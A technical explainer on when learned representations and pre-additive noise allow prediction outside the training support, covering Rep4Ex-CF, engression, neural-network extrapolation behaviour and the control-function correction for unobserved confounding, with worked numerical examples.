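# Extrapolation Beyond the Training Support by Learned Representations: When It Holds and How It Degrades

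## Why prediction outside the observed inputs needs assumptions

Extrapolation is prediction at input values that the training data could not have contained. Examples include predicting the effect of a high dose of a drug from tests at low doses, or forecasting the tenth year from two years of measurements. Learning theory offers guarantees for new inputs from the same range as the training inputs, but much less for inputs outside that range.

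One family of methods uses representation learning, which trains models to turn raw measurements into a smaller set of more useful quantities. These methods try to recover hidden features that the input affects in a simple way, usually by shifting them linearly. If the shift is linear, the doses already tried are enough to work out how far an untried dose will move the features. The methods must still find those features and learn how they affect the outcome.

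### The model and its terms

For example, an experimenter might choose the dose of a drug to give to cells in a dish. The action variable A is the dose on a logarithmic scale, where 0 stands for one unit of concentration, 1 for ten units and −2 for a hundredth of a unit. The drug changes the hidden features Z, which describe each cell's internal state, such as the activity of a signalling pathway that no instrument measures directly. The observed features X are the measured counts of thousands of gene transcripts. The outcome Y could be growth over the next day.

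Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, connect these quantities in a model that comes to this:

- Z = MA + V
- X = g(Z)
- Y = f(Z) + U, where U averages zero
- A is independent of the pair (V, U)

M is a fixed, unknown matrix that converts doses into shifts of the cell state. V is the residual variation, the part of Z that the dose does not explain, such as each cell's stage in its division cycle. The mixing function g is the unknown and usually nonlinear map from states to measurements. The model assumes that two different states never produce the same X and that there is no measurement error, although gene counts do have it. An encoder is a learned map from X to an estimate of Z. The function f gives the effect of the state on the outcome and can take any shape, while U is everything else that affects the outcome.

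V and U may depend on each other. Suppose one edge of the dish is warmer, but nobody recorded the temperature. Warmth raises the pathway's activity and also speeds growth independently of the pathway. A plot of growth against pathway activity then mixes the effect of the pathway with the effect of the warmth. This is unobserved confounding, and the usual remedy is to estimate V and include the estimate in the outcome regression as a control variable.

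The linear step from A to Z is somewhat less restrictive than it looks, because A can include a known nonlinear transformation of the raw input, such as the logarithm used here. M must also have full row rank, which means that the actions can move Z in every direction and that A has at least as many components as Z. With a single drug, the model can therefore have only one hidden feature.

An intervention sets A to a chosen value whatever the circumstances. In Judea Pearl's do-notation, E[Y | do(A = a)] is the average outcome if the experimenter gives every cell the dose a. The ordinary conditional average, E[Y | A = a], is the average among cells that happened to receive a. The two can differ, for instance when doctors give larger doses to sicker patients. Here A is independent of V and U, as it would be if the laboratory drew the doses at random, so the two averages are equal at every dose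 in the training data.

At other doses the conditional average does not help, because there are no cells to average over. The interventional average still has a definite value. For an unseen dose a*, the model gives

E[Y | do(A = a*)] = E[f(Ma* + V)],

since U averages zero whatever the dose. This is the quantity that all the methods are after.

The training support is the set of input values that can occur in training. More exactly, a value belongs to it if every neighbourhood of that value has positive probability. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation error as the average loss over inputs drawn from outside the support. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) presents both this convention and a competing one, in which extrapolation begins outside the convex hull of the training points, the smallest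 region without dents or holes that contains them all. The two conventions differ when the support has a gap. If the laboratory tested doses from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, then 1.5 lies outside the support but inside the hull. Of the two, the definition by support fits the model above.

### Two models that agree in training and differ outside it

Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that regressing Y on A with a flexible method and reading off the curve at a dose outside the training support cannot work in general. Their short proof uses two models of the form above that have the same regression curve on the training support but give different answers elsewhere.

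In both models A is uniform between 0 and 1, everything is one-dimensional, and M = −1, so that Z = V − A. The outcome is an on–off signal plus noise. In the first model the signal is 1 when Z lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. In the second it is 1 when Z lies between −2 and 0. The distribution of V differs too:

- First model: V has density 1/12 between −4 and 2, with an exponentially falling tail on each side that holds probability 1/4.
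- Second model: V has density 1/12 between −2 and 1, density 1/24 between −5 and −2, and an exponential tail on each side that holds probability 5/16.

Both densities integrate to 1 (6/12 + 2/4 in the first, 3/12 + 3/24 + 10/16 in the second). At dose a, the average outcome is the probability that the signal is on, which happens when V falls between a − 1 and a + 1 in the first model and between a − 2 and a in the second. In each model, the average outcome is therefore the area under the density across a window of width 2.

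For any a between 0 and 1, the first window lies inside (−1, 2) and the second inside (−2, 1). Both densities are 1/12 there, so both models give 2 × 1/12 = 1/6. For a between −3 and −2, the first window lies inside (−4, −1), where the first density is still 1/12, so the first model still gives 1/6. The second window lies inside (−5, −2), where the second density is 1/24, so the second model gives 1/12. One displayed line of the published proof wrongly gives a lower bound of 1/2 for the first model's value, because it uses the exponential tail of the first density, which applies only below −4. The conclusion still holds because the correct values, 1/6 and 1/12, also differ.

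The same arithmetic works at other doses:

| Dose a | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 |
| −1 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 0.5 (in training support) | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.241 | 0.281 |

A regression on the training data would give a flat line at 1/6, and most people would extend that line. Between doses −3 and 0, the extended line would be right under the first model and wrong under the second. At dose 2, it would be wrong under both.

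Confounding does not cause this problem, since V and U are independent in both models. If U also has the same distribution in both, the joint distribution of A and Y in training is identical, so measuring more cells would not show which model is correct. Observing Z would quickly distinguish them, because a plot of Y against Z, unlike a regression of Y on A, shows whether the signal switches on at −1 or at −2.

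Exact ties like this one are artificial, but near ties are common. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, bound how well any test can separate two candidate curves using only data from the training range. If the curves have a root-mean-square difference of ε in that range, the noise has standard deviation σ, and there are n observations, then no test can be right with probability above Φ(√n · ε / 2σ) under both candidates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 observations and a gap one hundredth the size of the noise, the bound is about 52%. Cross-validation is one such test, so when two curves are this close, a good held-out score inside the range is almost no evidence about which one continues correctly. Unlike the exact tie above, a near tie can be resolved with enough data, but the number of observations needed grows with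 the square of σ/ε.

### What ordinary neural networks do outside their data

A neural network fitted to doses between 0 and 1 will return a number at dose 3, but that number depends mostly on how the network is built.

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that every straight ray from the origin eventually enters one region and stays in it. As a result, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence in a single class approaches 100% along almost every ray. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix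 It*, proved that at any fixed depth and width, the outputs of ReLU networks approach a linear function far from the origin, while those of networks with tanh units, which level off on both sides, approach a constant.

Xu and colleagues found that the predictions of trained ReLU networks become nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range. When they fitted straight lines to these predictions, R² was always above 0.99. They also proved, for two-layer networks, that the slope converges at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The proof assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* later extended the linear result to any number of layers. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under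 the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found an exception in the same idealised setting, where predictions near the origin are quadratic if all the training data lie extremely far from it. This exception doesn't make extrapolation reliable, because the curve still comes from the kernel and need not match the target.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3 and tested them outside that range. A ReLU network that has learned the slope at the edge continues roughly along the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. Their sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Their GELU network grew in both directions. Each GELU unit, a type common in language models, is flat on one side and linear on the other, but the fit used units facing each way. At x = 200 the network returned about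 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

The choice of activation function can greatly reduce extrapolation error and still leave the prediction inaccurate. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes networks fitted to two years of soil settlement, all with training errors of 2 to 3 mm. When the predictions were extended to ten years, the ReLU network was off by 104 mm and the tanh and sigmoid networks by 32 mm. The tanh and sigmoid networks had smaller errors because their predictions level off, as settlement does, but they levelled off too early.

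Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern when the input has many dimensions. They trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. The predictions drifted towards a constant, usually close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. They propose that the weights respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs occupy. An unfamiliar input falls partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the network's constant terms dominate the output. This tendency has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and Kang and colleagues do not claim to know exactly when it holds.

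Rocha and colleagues attribute the two patterns to different settings. Unlimited growth occurs in regression networks with few inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, while bounded outputs, normalisation layers and high-dimensional inputs favour the drift to a constant. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) support the claim about normalisation in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proving that a single layer that rescales its activations to a standard mean and spread keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded at any distance from the data. Without such a layer, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Bounded predictions can still be far from correct, and in their tests on a quadratic the normalised networks' predictions flattened out.

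For the drug example, this suggests that a plain ReLU network that predicts growth from dose will extrapolate in a straight line beyond the tested doses. A deep network given unusual gene counts may instead predict close to the average growth in the training set, an error that is harder to notice.

Networks extrapolate well when the way they continue beyond the training data matches the true function. Xu and colleagues proved that ReLU networks learn a linear target everywhere, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, extrapolation failed when one input dimension was held constant during training. Changing the inputs can also make extrapolation work. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on sin(x) between −π and π. Given x itself, it had an error of 0.3% inside that range and 156% between π and 3π. Given sin x and cos x as inputs, an identical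 network had an error of 0.3% in both places. Those inputs force the output to be periodic, which would have ruined the predictions outside the training range if the data had come from a polynomial that approximates the sine curve only between −π and π.

### New doses, new combinations and new cell states

"Unseen" covers several situations, and an assumption that handles one may be useless in another.

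The simplest case is a new value of A. For example, training covers doses from 0 to 1, and we want a prediction at dose 3. The model includes a linear step for this case because that step determines how far the new dose moves Z.

A new combination of known drugs or gene knockouts can also lie outside the support. Suppose the laboratory has data on untreated cells, cells with drug one and cells with drug two. If 1 means a drug is present and 0 means it is absent, these are the pairs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair (1, 1) is outside the support, although each drug has been observed alone. Such gaps are unavoidable because even 100 genes allow 4,950 pairs of knockouts and 161,700 triples. For this case, *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) assumes that each intervention shifts the hidden features by a fixed amount and that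 the shifts add. Its guarantee covers any unseen intervention that is a linear combination of those in training. A drug that has never been tested, alone or in combination, has no known shift to add, so predicting its effect requires prior knowledge from another source. A new cell type poses a different problem because any or all of M, g and f may have changed.

A test can also involve new regions of Z, which need not coincide with new values of A. Let M = 1, let the laboratory test only the doses 0 and 1, and let V range from −1 to 1. The training cells then have states between −1 and 2. A dose of 0.5 is new, but it produces states between −0.5 and 1.5, which are all within the training range. A dose of 2 produces states between 1 and 3, and the data contain no information about f above 2. If the shape of f is unrestricted there, knowing the shift exactly does not help. A familiar dose may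 also produce states that no training cell had, if it is given to unusually stressed cells.

Saengkyongam and colleagues require all the states that the new dose can produce, Ma* + supp(V), to lie within M supp(A) + supp(V), the states that training could produce. If V can take any value, as a normally distributed V can, every dose meets this condition. Because V enters before f acts, each dose spreads the cells over a range of states. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, call this kind of variation pre-additive noise and distinguish it from post-additive noise such as U, which is added after f and gives no information about f's shape. In the two-model example V could take any value, so the training cells already covered every state that a dose of −2.5 could produce. The regression of Y on A still failed because it did not use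 the states.

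## How variation in the hidden features extends the range

Suppose for now that an instrument measures each cell's state Z directly and that V and U are independent. Then there are no hidden features to learn and no confounding to correct, but this simplified case still shows where the extra range comes from.

The quantity to predict is still E[f(Ma* + V)], the average outcome at an unseen dose a*. It depends on f only at the states where Ma* + V falls, so a mistake about f anywhere else does no harm. With Z in hand, the prediction takes four steps:

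1. Regress Z on A. The slope is M, because A is independent of V.
2. Subtract the effect of the dose from each cell's state to get its residual, v = z − Ma.
3. Regress Y on Z with a flexible method to estimate f.
4. Add Ma* to every cell's residual, apply the estimated f to each result, and average.

The dose A has to vary for step 1 to give M, and V has to vary for step 3 to give f at states that the doses alone would not reach. If V were constant, each dose would produce a single state, and step 3 would amount to a regression of Y on A. If V were normally distributed and there were only one dose, the data would cover f at every state, but they could not show how far a new dose moves the cells.

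### The support condition

Step 3 gives f only at states that occur in training, which is why Ma* + supp(V) must lie within M supp(A) + supp(V), where supp(V) is the set of values that V can take.

Let M = 1, and let A and V both lie between −1 and 1. The training states then lie between −2 and 2. A dose of 3 produces states between 2 and 4, which overlap the training range only at 2. Steps 1 and 2 still work perfectly, but they lead to states where nobody has measured growth.

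The condition fails well before dose 3. At dose 1.2 the states run from 0.2 to 2.2, and those above 2 did not occur in training. When V is bounded and the tested doses fill an interval, no dose outside the interval meets the condition. The highest training state comes from the cell with the largest V at the highest tested dose, and a cell with the same V exceeds that state at any higher dose. Bounded variation in V can therefore fill gaps between tested doses but cannot give an exact average beyond the last one, though it can still give a good approximation nearby. If V is uniform, only a tenth of the cells at dose 1.2 have states above 2, so a moderate error in f for those states changes the average little.

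Saengkyongam and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that V can take any value, so that every dose meets the condition.

### Why accuracy fades with distance

The condition depends only on which states can occur, so it does not guarantee accuracy, which depends on how often they occur. Let M = 1 again, with V standard normal and a* = 3. The states at that dose centre on 3, so half of them exceed 3 and about a sixth exceed 4. States this high are rare in training, and rarer still if the training doses covered a narrow range. The table gives expected numbers per 10,000 cells.

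| Cells | States above 3 | States above 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At dose 3 | 5,000 | 1,587 |
| In training, A uniform on [−1.2, 1.2] | 60 | 3 |
| In training, A uniform on [−0.7, 0.7] | 26 | 1 |
| In training, A uniform on [−0.2, 0.2] | 14 | 0.4 |

About 0.6% of the training cells have states above 3 with the widest range, and 0.14% with the narrowest. Half of the average at dose 3 therefore depends on about 60 noisy observations with the widest range and 14 with the narrowest. At dose 5, half of the states exceed 5, but only about one training cell in 140,000 does, even with the widest range. The theory allows the prediction at dose 5, but no realistic sample would cover those states.

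Beyond the range of the data, the estimated average outcome depends on how the fitted curve continues. Suppose f(z) = −2z + 10 sin z and the true average outcome at dose 3 is −5.1. An estimate of f that is exact up to z = 3 and flat afterwards gives −1.2. One that instead continues in a straight line, as a ReLU network roughly would, gives −6.0. The straight line comes fairly close because f happens to keep falling until z is about 4.9.

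A narrow range of doses also makes M harder to estimate. With 10,000 cells, the standard error of the slope is about 0.087 if A is uniform on [−0.2, 0.2] and 0.014 if it is uniform on [−1.2, 1.2]. At dose 3 these errors triple, so the predicted shift is typically off by 0.26 with the narrow range and 0.04 with the wide one. With the f above, the average outcome falls by about 8 per unit of dose near 3, so the predicted outcome is off by about 2 with the narrow range and 0.3 with the wide one.

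### A simulation with three training ranges

Saengkyongam and colleagues used the same f to test their full method, Rep4Ex-CF, with one action variable and one hidden feature. They drew A uniformly from [−g, g], with g set to 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2, and generated 10,000 observations each time. They repeated each setting 10 times and compared the method with an ordinary neural network that regressed Y on A.

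The test was harder than the calculation above because the method received only a two-dimensional X, which a random neural network had produced from Z, and because U contained the term V³/5, which introduced confounding. The simulation also randomly drew M, between −2 and 2, and the variance of V, so the counts in the table illustrate the problem but do not describe these datasets.

At g = 1.2, the estimated curve of average outcome against dose matched the true curve almost perfectly beyond the training range. The match was worse at 0.7 and worst at 0.2. The ordinary network failed to extrapolate. The improvement with larger g agrees with the coverage argument, but the experiment can't isolate coverage as the cause, because a wider range also gives a better estimate of M, provides more varied data for learning the encoder, and brings any fixed test dose closer to the training data. For example,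 a dose of 2 is ten times the largest training dose when g = 0.2, but less than twice it when g = 1.2.

### Engression

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, had already used variation of this kind to extrapolate without measuring any states. Their model has an input A and an outcome Y and nothing in between. In the notation used here, its simplest form is

Y = f(A + V).

Here V is pre-additive noise. In the usual regression model, Y = f(A) + U, the noise is post-additive, so every outcome at dose 2 is f(2) plus noise, and no outcome in the data depends on f(3). In the pre-additive model, a cell with V = 1 at dose 2 has the outcome f(3) exactly, but nobody knows which cells have V = 1.

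If f is strictly increasing, the distribution of outcomes solves this. Suppose f(z) = e^z, the doses run from −2 to 2, and V is standard normal. Since V has median zero, the median outcome at dose a is e^a. At dose 0, the 97.5th percentile of the outcomes is about 7.1, which is also the median outcome at dose 1.96, so the 97.5th percentile of V is 1.96. At dose 2, the 97.5th percentile of the outcomes is about 52.5, which must be f(2 + 1.96) = f(3.96), the value of f nearly two units beyond the last tested dose.

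A regression that fits only the average or the median discards this information. Engression instead trains a network to generate outcomes from the input and random noise. Its loss is the average of |Y − S| − ½|S − S′|, where Y is the observed outcome and S and S′ are two independent outcomes generated for the same input. The first term penalizes distance from the observed outcome, and the second favors spread among the generated outcomes, which would otherwise all move to the median. With unlimited data, the loss is minimized only when the generated and true distributions agree.

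Shen and Meinshausen proved that if V is unbounded and f is strictly monotone and twice differentiable, the outcome distributions inside the training support determine those at every other input. Under the same assumptions, a post-additive model places no constraint on the outcome distributions outside the support. They also proved that if V is bounded by ±v_max and has a symmetric distribution, and the training inputs include everything up to a_max, engression recovers f as far as a_max + v_max, so a larger noise bound extends the range. This result also requires f to be nonlinear and the model to be correct.

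For bounded V, the median outcome is exact up to a_max + v_max, but the average is not exact anywhere beyond a_max, for the reason given under the support condition. Shen and Meinshausen measured the remaining uncertainty as the largest gap between two models that agree throughout the training range. Suppose f never rises faster than L per unit, V is uniform on [−1, 1], and the new input lies 0.2 beyond the training range. The uncertainty about the average is then 0.01L with engression and 0.2L with ordinary regression. At a distance of 2, it is L with engression and 2L with ordinary regression, so engression's relative advantage shrinks with distance.

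Engression requires far less measurement than Rep4Ex-CF but much stronger assumptions about f. Its guarantee does not cover −2z + 10 sin z, because that function rises and falls. A method that recovers Z can plot Y against Z and fit a curve of any shape. Recovering Z also makes post-additive noise less of a problem, because the noise averages out, whereas in engression it distorts the percentiles. Shen and Meinshausen proved that a quadratic f can still be recovered when the pre-additive and post-additive noise are both unbounded and symmetric, but they did not settle the general case.

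They also studied what happens when the noise is entirely post-additive, which violates engression's assumption. In their example, f is quadratic and the training data cover only two input values. Engression converges to the straight line through the average outputs at those two values. This line is wrong but unique, whereas infinitely many quadratics fit the two averages equally well and ordinary regression provides no basis for choosing among them.

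In simulations with four nonlinear functions, the training inputs stopped at 2 and the noise was normal. Engression's estimates of the median stayed close to the truth up to about 4 and then drifted away. This fits the theory, since with a finite sample, normal noise in practice reaches only about two standard deviations. With larger noise, the estimates stayed accurate further out.

Shen and Meinshausen ran tests on real data, using pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. They split each dataset at a quantile of the input, trained on one side and tested on the other, which gave 590 configurations. They counted how often each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method by more than 30%. This happened in 14% of configurations for engression, 34% for linear regression and 60% for a neural network trained on squared error, with the two network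 methods averaged over their settings. They predicted each variable of a pair from the other, so the pre-additive model was wrong in at least one direction unless the relation was linear. The results therefore suggest that engression can tolerate a wrong model to some extent. Linear methods often came second, possibly because many of the relations were close to linear outside the training range, which would make them a mild test of nonlinear extrapolation.

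### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, extended the idea to inputs that training varies only one at a time. Their method, DExtrI, gives each input a separate effect and adds one or more interaction terms. With two drugs and one interaction, the model is

Y = f₁(A₁) + f₂(A₂) + r(b₁A₁ + b₂A₂ + V).

Testing either drug alone shows r over a range of arguments, and variation in V widens that range. If V is unbounded, single-drug tests cover every argument that the combination can produce. Separating r, b₁ and b₂ from the individual effects still requires strong assumptions. The interaction part must be strictly monotone in the noise, and each interaction function must be a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, but not itself a polynomial. If there are several interactions, the noise must also enter them through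 functions that grow at different rates. The neural networks that implement DExtrI do not enforce all of these assumptions.

On a screen of 38 cancer drugs, Šola and colleagues trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 drug-combination measurements. DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, against 1.48 for engression and 1.68 for an additive network, which does not model interactions. Errors are scaled so that 1 equals the variance of the training outcomes, so even the best predictions were rough. On a second screen, with 101 drugs, the additive network did better (0.73 against 0.82).

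Šola and colleagues also predicted the error rates of small neural networks at untried combinations of five training settings, using 39 runs in which they varied one setting at a time. DExtrI had the lowest average error on seven of eight tasks, though its lead over engression was negligible on one of them. On the eighth, its error was 3.38 and engression's was 1.83. They attribute DExtrI's higher error there to an unusually flat response, which leaves little interaction to model.

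*ANGLE* (2026) adapts engression to outcomes that are angles, such as wind directions. Noise on a circle is bounded, so the assumption of unbounded noise cannot hold. *ANGLE* instead restricts f to real-analytic functions, whose values on any interval determine them everywhere else. The resulting guarantee covers only inputs within some positive distance of the training support.

Other work uses engression as a component. *Frugal, Flexible, Faithful* (2025) uses it to build a simulator of causal data, and uses engression's extrapolation results to relax the usual conditions for identifying causal effects. *Deep Generative Spatiotemporal Engression for Probabilistic Forecasting of Epidemics* (2026) uses pre-additive noise partly for extrapolation and partly because passing noise through a nonlinear function can give more varied forecast distributions.

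Some researchers add the noise themselves. *Beyond the Training Data* (2025) describes a climate model with neural-network components that are trained with normally distributed noise added to their inputs to help them transfer to a new domain. The training procedure increases the noise until the fit worsens by more than a set tolerance. The paper cites engression as an inspiration, but noise added after the outcome was measured does not supply the same information. If a researcher changes a recorded dose from 2 to 3, the measured outcome still comes from dose 2. The added noise may make a network smoother and more stable, but only variation that was present when the outcome arose can show how f behaves beyond the recorded range.

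Cen and colleagues add artificial noise to language models by inserting synonyms at random into the preceding text before the model predicts the next word, both in training and in use. They prove that extrapolation uncertainty is zero if every unseen text has the same distribution of altered versions as some training text. Any model of this kind then gives both texts the same predictions, which are correct only if the texts have the same continuations. In tests on three small language models, the method scored highest on similarity to human writing in all but one of the reported comparisons, including on text from sources outside the training data. These results support the method's practical value, but the experiments did not test whether the condition in the proof holds.

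## Unobserved confounding and the control-variable correction

The previous section's calculations assumed that V and U are independent. If they are dependent, regressing Y on Z no longer gives f. In the dish with the warm edge, for example, growth rises faster with pathway activity than it would from the pathway alone. Economists handle this problem with an instrument, a variable that changes the quantity of interest but is independent of the unobserved causes of the outcome. Here the dose A is the instrument.

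### Why the regression of Y on Z is biased

With unlimited data, regressing Y on Z gives

E[Y | Z = z] = f(z) + E[U | Z = z].

Since Z = MA + V, a cell with a high state tends to have a high V. If V and U rise together, the cell also tends to have a high U, so the last term is not zero. The quantity to predict, E[f(Ma* + V)], has no such term, because setting the dose does not change V or U.

For a numerical example, let M = 1, let V be standard normal, and let U = rV + noise. Doses drawn uniformly from −1.2 to 1.2 have variance 0.48, and treating them as normal keeps the arithmetic simple. Z then has variance 1.48, of which V supplies 1/1.48, or 68%. It follows that E[U | Z = z] = 0.68rz, and the regression gives f(z) + 0.68rz. Averaged over the states at dose a*, the error is 0.68r × a*, which is 2.0r at dose 3. (With uniform doses the exact figure is about 2.2r.)

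| Tested doses | Error at dose 1 | Error at dose 3 | Error at dose 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 to 1.2 | 0.7r | 2.0r | 3.4r |
| −0.7 to 0.7 | 0.9r | 2.6r | 4.3r |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 1.0r | 3.0r | 4.9r |

Unlike adding cells, widening the range of doses would reduce these errors, because the dose would then account for more of the variation in Z.

Ordinary cross-validation favours the biased curve. Suppose r = 0.9 and U has variance 1. Within the training range, the biased curve predicts individual outcomes with a mean squared error of 0.45, compared with 1.0 for the true f, because a cell's state carries information about its U. At dose 3, the biased curve's error is 3.6, while the true f's is still 1.0.

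### The correction step by step

Saengkyongam and colleagues correct the bias with a method that econometricians call the control function approach. With Z observed, it modifies the previous section's procedure:

1. Get M and each cell's residual v as before, by regressing Z on A.
2. Regress Y on Z and V together, restricting the fit to a sum ν(z) + ψ(v).
3. Keep ν and discard ψ.
4. Shift the residuals by Ma* and average as before, with ν in place of f. Then subtract the amount by which the training average of ν(z) exceeds the training average of Y.

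Step 2 works because, among cells with the same V, only the dose makes Z vary, and the dose is independent of U. Therefore

E[Y | Z = z, V = v] = f(z) + E[U | V = v] = f(z) + λ(v),

where λ(v) is the average U among cells with residual v. In the numerical example, λ(v) = rv.

The fit can recover f and λ only up to a constant, since adding 5 to one and subtracting 5 from the other leaves the fit unchanged. Because U averages zero, f(Z) and Y have the same average, and step 4 uses this to subtract the constant. The published pseudocode uses sums in this step, where the theorem uses averages.

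Extrapolation is possible because the fit is restricted to a sum. At dose 3, a cell with V = 0 has state 3. Training doses stop at 1.2, so a training cell reaches state 3 only if its V is at least 1.8, and none combines state 3 with V = 0. The average V among training cells at state 3 is about 2.2. The additive fit gets f(3) from these high-V cells by subtracting their λ(v), which it can estimate because cells with the same V also occur at other states.

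If warmth also changed how strongly the pathway affects growth, the sum would be the wrong model, and the prediction would need combinations of Z and V that occur only at the new dose. *Quantile Regression with Censoring and Endogeneity* (2011) recounts that the original analysis covered only unobserved terms that add in both equations, and that Imbens and Newey later removed this restriction. Their extension allows for such models but does not supply the missing combinations of Z and V.

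The discarded ψ is useful for predicting a cell's growth after its state has been measured. Suppose a cell was given dose 3 and its measured state is 4. With M = 1, its V must be 4 − 3 = 1, so the best prediction of its growth is f(4) + λ(1). More generally, for dose a* and measured state z, the best prediction is f(z) + λ(z − Ma*).

All of this also holds for an encoder's output if the encoder identifies Z up to an affine map. Applying a linear map to Z applies the same map to M and V, and the fitted ν absorbs its inverse.

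### What separates the two parts

The two-step estimator comes from *Nonparametric Estimation of Triangular Simultaneous Equations Models* (Newey, Powell and Vella, 1999). The paper estimates the first step nonparametrically, so that step would not give the shift at an untested dose.

To see when the data determine f and λ, suppose two different pairs of functions fit equally well. Let h and k be the differences between the two versions of f and of λ, respectively. Then h(Ma + v) + k(v) = 0 for every dose a and residual v that can occur. Differentiating with respect to a gives h′(Ma + v)M = 0. If M is not zero (or, with several features, has full row rank), h has zero slope wherever there are data.

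Even if its slope is zero wherever there are data, h can take different constant values in separate regions. Suppose the dish contains two types of cell, one with V between 0 and 1 and the other with V between 5 and 6, and the doses run from 0 to 1. The states then lie between 0 and 2 or between 5 and 7. If the second type grows one unit faster, either f or λ could be one unit higher for that type, and both versions can be smooth because there are no data in the gap. At dose 5 the first type would reach states between 5 and 6, and the two versions' predictions for it would differ by one unit.

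*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by requiring the set of possible pairs of V and A to be convex, apart from its boundary. It also requires f and λ to be differentiable, and it gives a full proof. Saengkyongam and colleagues, who rely on the result, believe that the 1999 argument omitted the convexity condition. They let V take any value, so the condition restricts only the doses, which must fill an unbroken interval when there is a single drug. This is stricter than necessary, because when V can take any value, the derivative argument covers every state as long as the doses include some interval.

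A few separate doses are not enough in general to determine f. If the laboratory tests only doses 0 and 1, a function that repeats with period 1, such as sin(2πz), can be added to f and subtracted from λ without changing the fit. Gnecco and colleagues prove that separate doses are enough if λ is linear, the states produced by different doses overlap, and together the doses move the features in every direction that A can.

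Even when the data determine both parts, the estimates can be poor if the dose barely moves the cells, because Z and V are then almost the same variable. Han (2019) studies this problem, known as weak instruments, in the same two-equation model. If f and λ are both linear, the standard error of f's slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the doses, so it is six times as large for doses between −0.2 and 0.2 as for doses between −1.2 and 1.2. This is another reason Rep4Ex-CF did better with wider training ranges in the earlier simulation. Errors in the estimated V, such as those from observation noise, also weaken the correction.

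### The confounding test of Rep4Ex-CF

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the full method at four levels of confounding. They reused f and the widest training range, −1.2 to 1.2, from the earlier simulation, but made V and U jointly normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They report that extrapolation was equally good at all four levels.

The test is fairly easy. When V and U are jointly normal, λ is a straight line, the simplest correction there is. The confounding is also small relative to the outcome. With M = 1, the true average outcome ranges between −5.1 and 5.1 over doses from −3 to 3. By the normal approximation above, a method without any correction would be off at dose 3 by 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8 at the three non-zero correlations. Only the last would be conspicuous on a plot of the curves. (The simulation drew M at random, so the actual figures differ.)

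The paper also lacks the most informative comparison, a regression of Y on the features without the control variable. It compares Rep4Ex-CF only with an ordinary network that regresses Y on A and a version of Rep4Ex-CF that receives the true Z. The ordinary network cannot show whether the correction helps, because A is independent of U, so the network's regression is unconfounded at every level. The network fails outside the training range for the reasons given in the first section.

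The earlier simulation with three training ranges is arguably better evidence, because its cubic term in U made λ curved. With M = 1 and V standard normal, leaving out the correction would produce an error of about 2.6 at dose 3, and it would grow faster than the dose. The close match at the widest training range would be hard to explain if the correction had failed.

### Confounding that the correction does not remove

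The method corrects for common causes of Z and Y, but only if A is independent of both V and U.

The extrapolation fails if A and Y have a common cause. Suppose richer nutrient medium speeds growth without affecting the pathway, and technicians tend to give higher doses to dishes with richer medium, so that U averages cA at dose A. With M = 1, A equals Z − V, so the fit adds cz to ν and −cv to ψ. The prediction at dose a* is then too high by c × a*, because setting the dose does not enrich the medium.

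If the common cause affects A and Z, step 1 gives the wrong M. Suppose cells with higher V tend to get higher doses, so that V rises by 0.2 on average per unit of dose. The regression gives a slope of 1.2 when the true M is 1, and the predicted states at dose 3 are too high by 0.6. For f(z) = −2z + 10 sin z, the prediction would be about −9.9, while the true average is −5.1. This error arises even if V and U are independent.

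A direct effect of A on Y, one that bypasses Z, often leaves the prediction correct. If the drug adds βA to growth directly, the fit again assigns βz to ν, and the prediction at a* includes β × a*. This time the extra term is correct, because setting the dose does cause the direct effect. Gnecco and colleagues make the same point about predicting Y when the distribution of A shifts. With more action variables than features, the prediction stays correct only if the direct effect is a combination of the rows of M. For example, if two drugs move a single feature equally, their direct effects must be equal too. Even when the prediction is correct, the fitted ν no longer gives the effect of the cell state alone.

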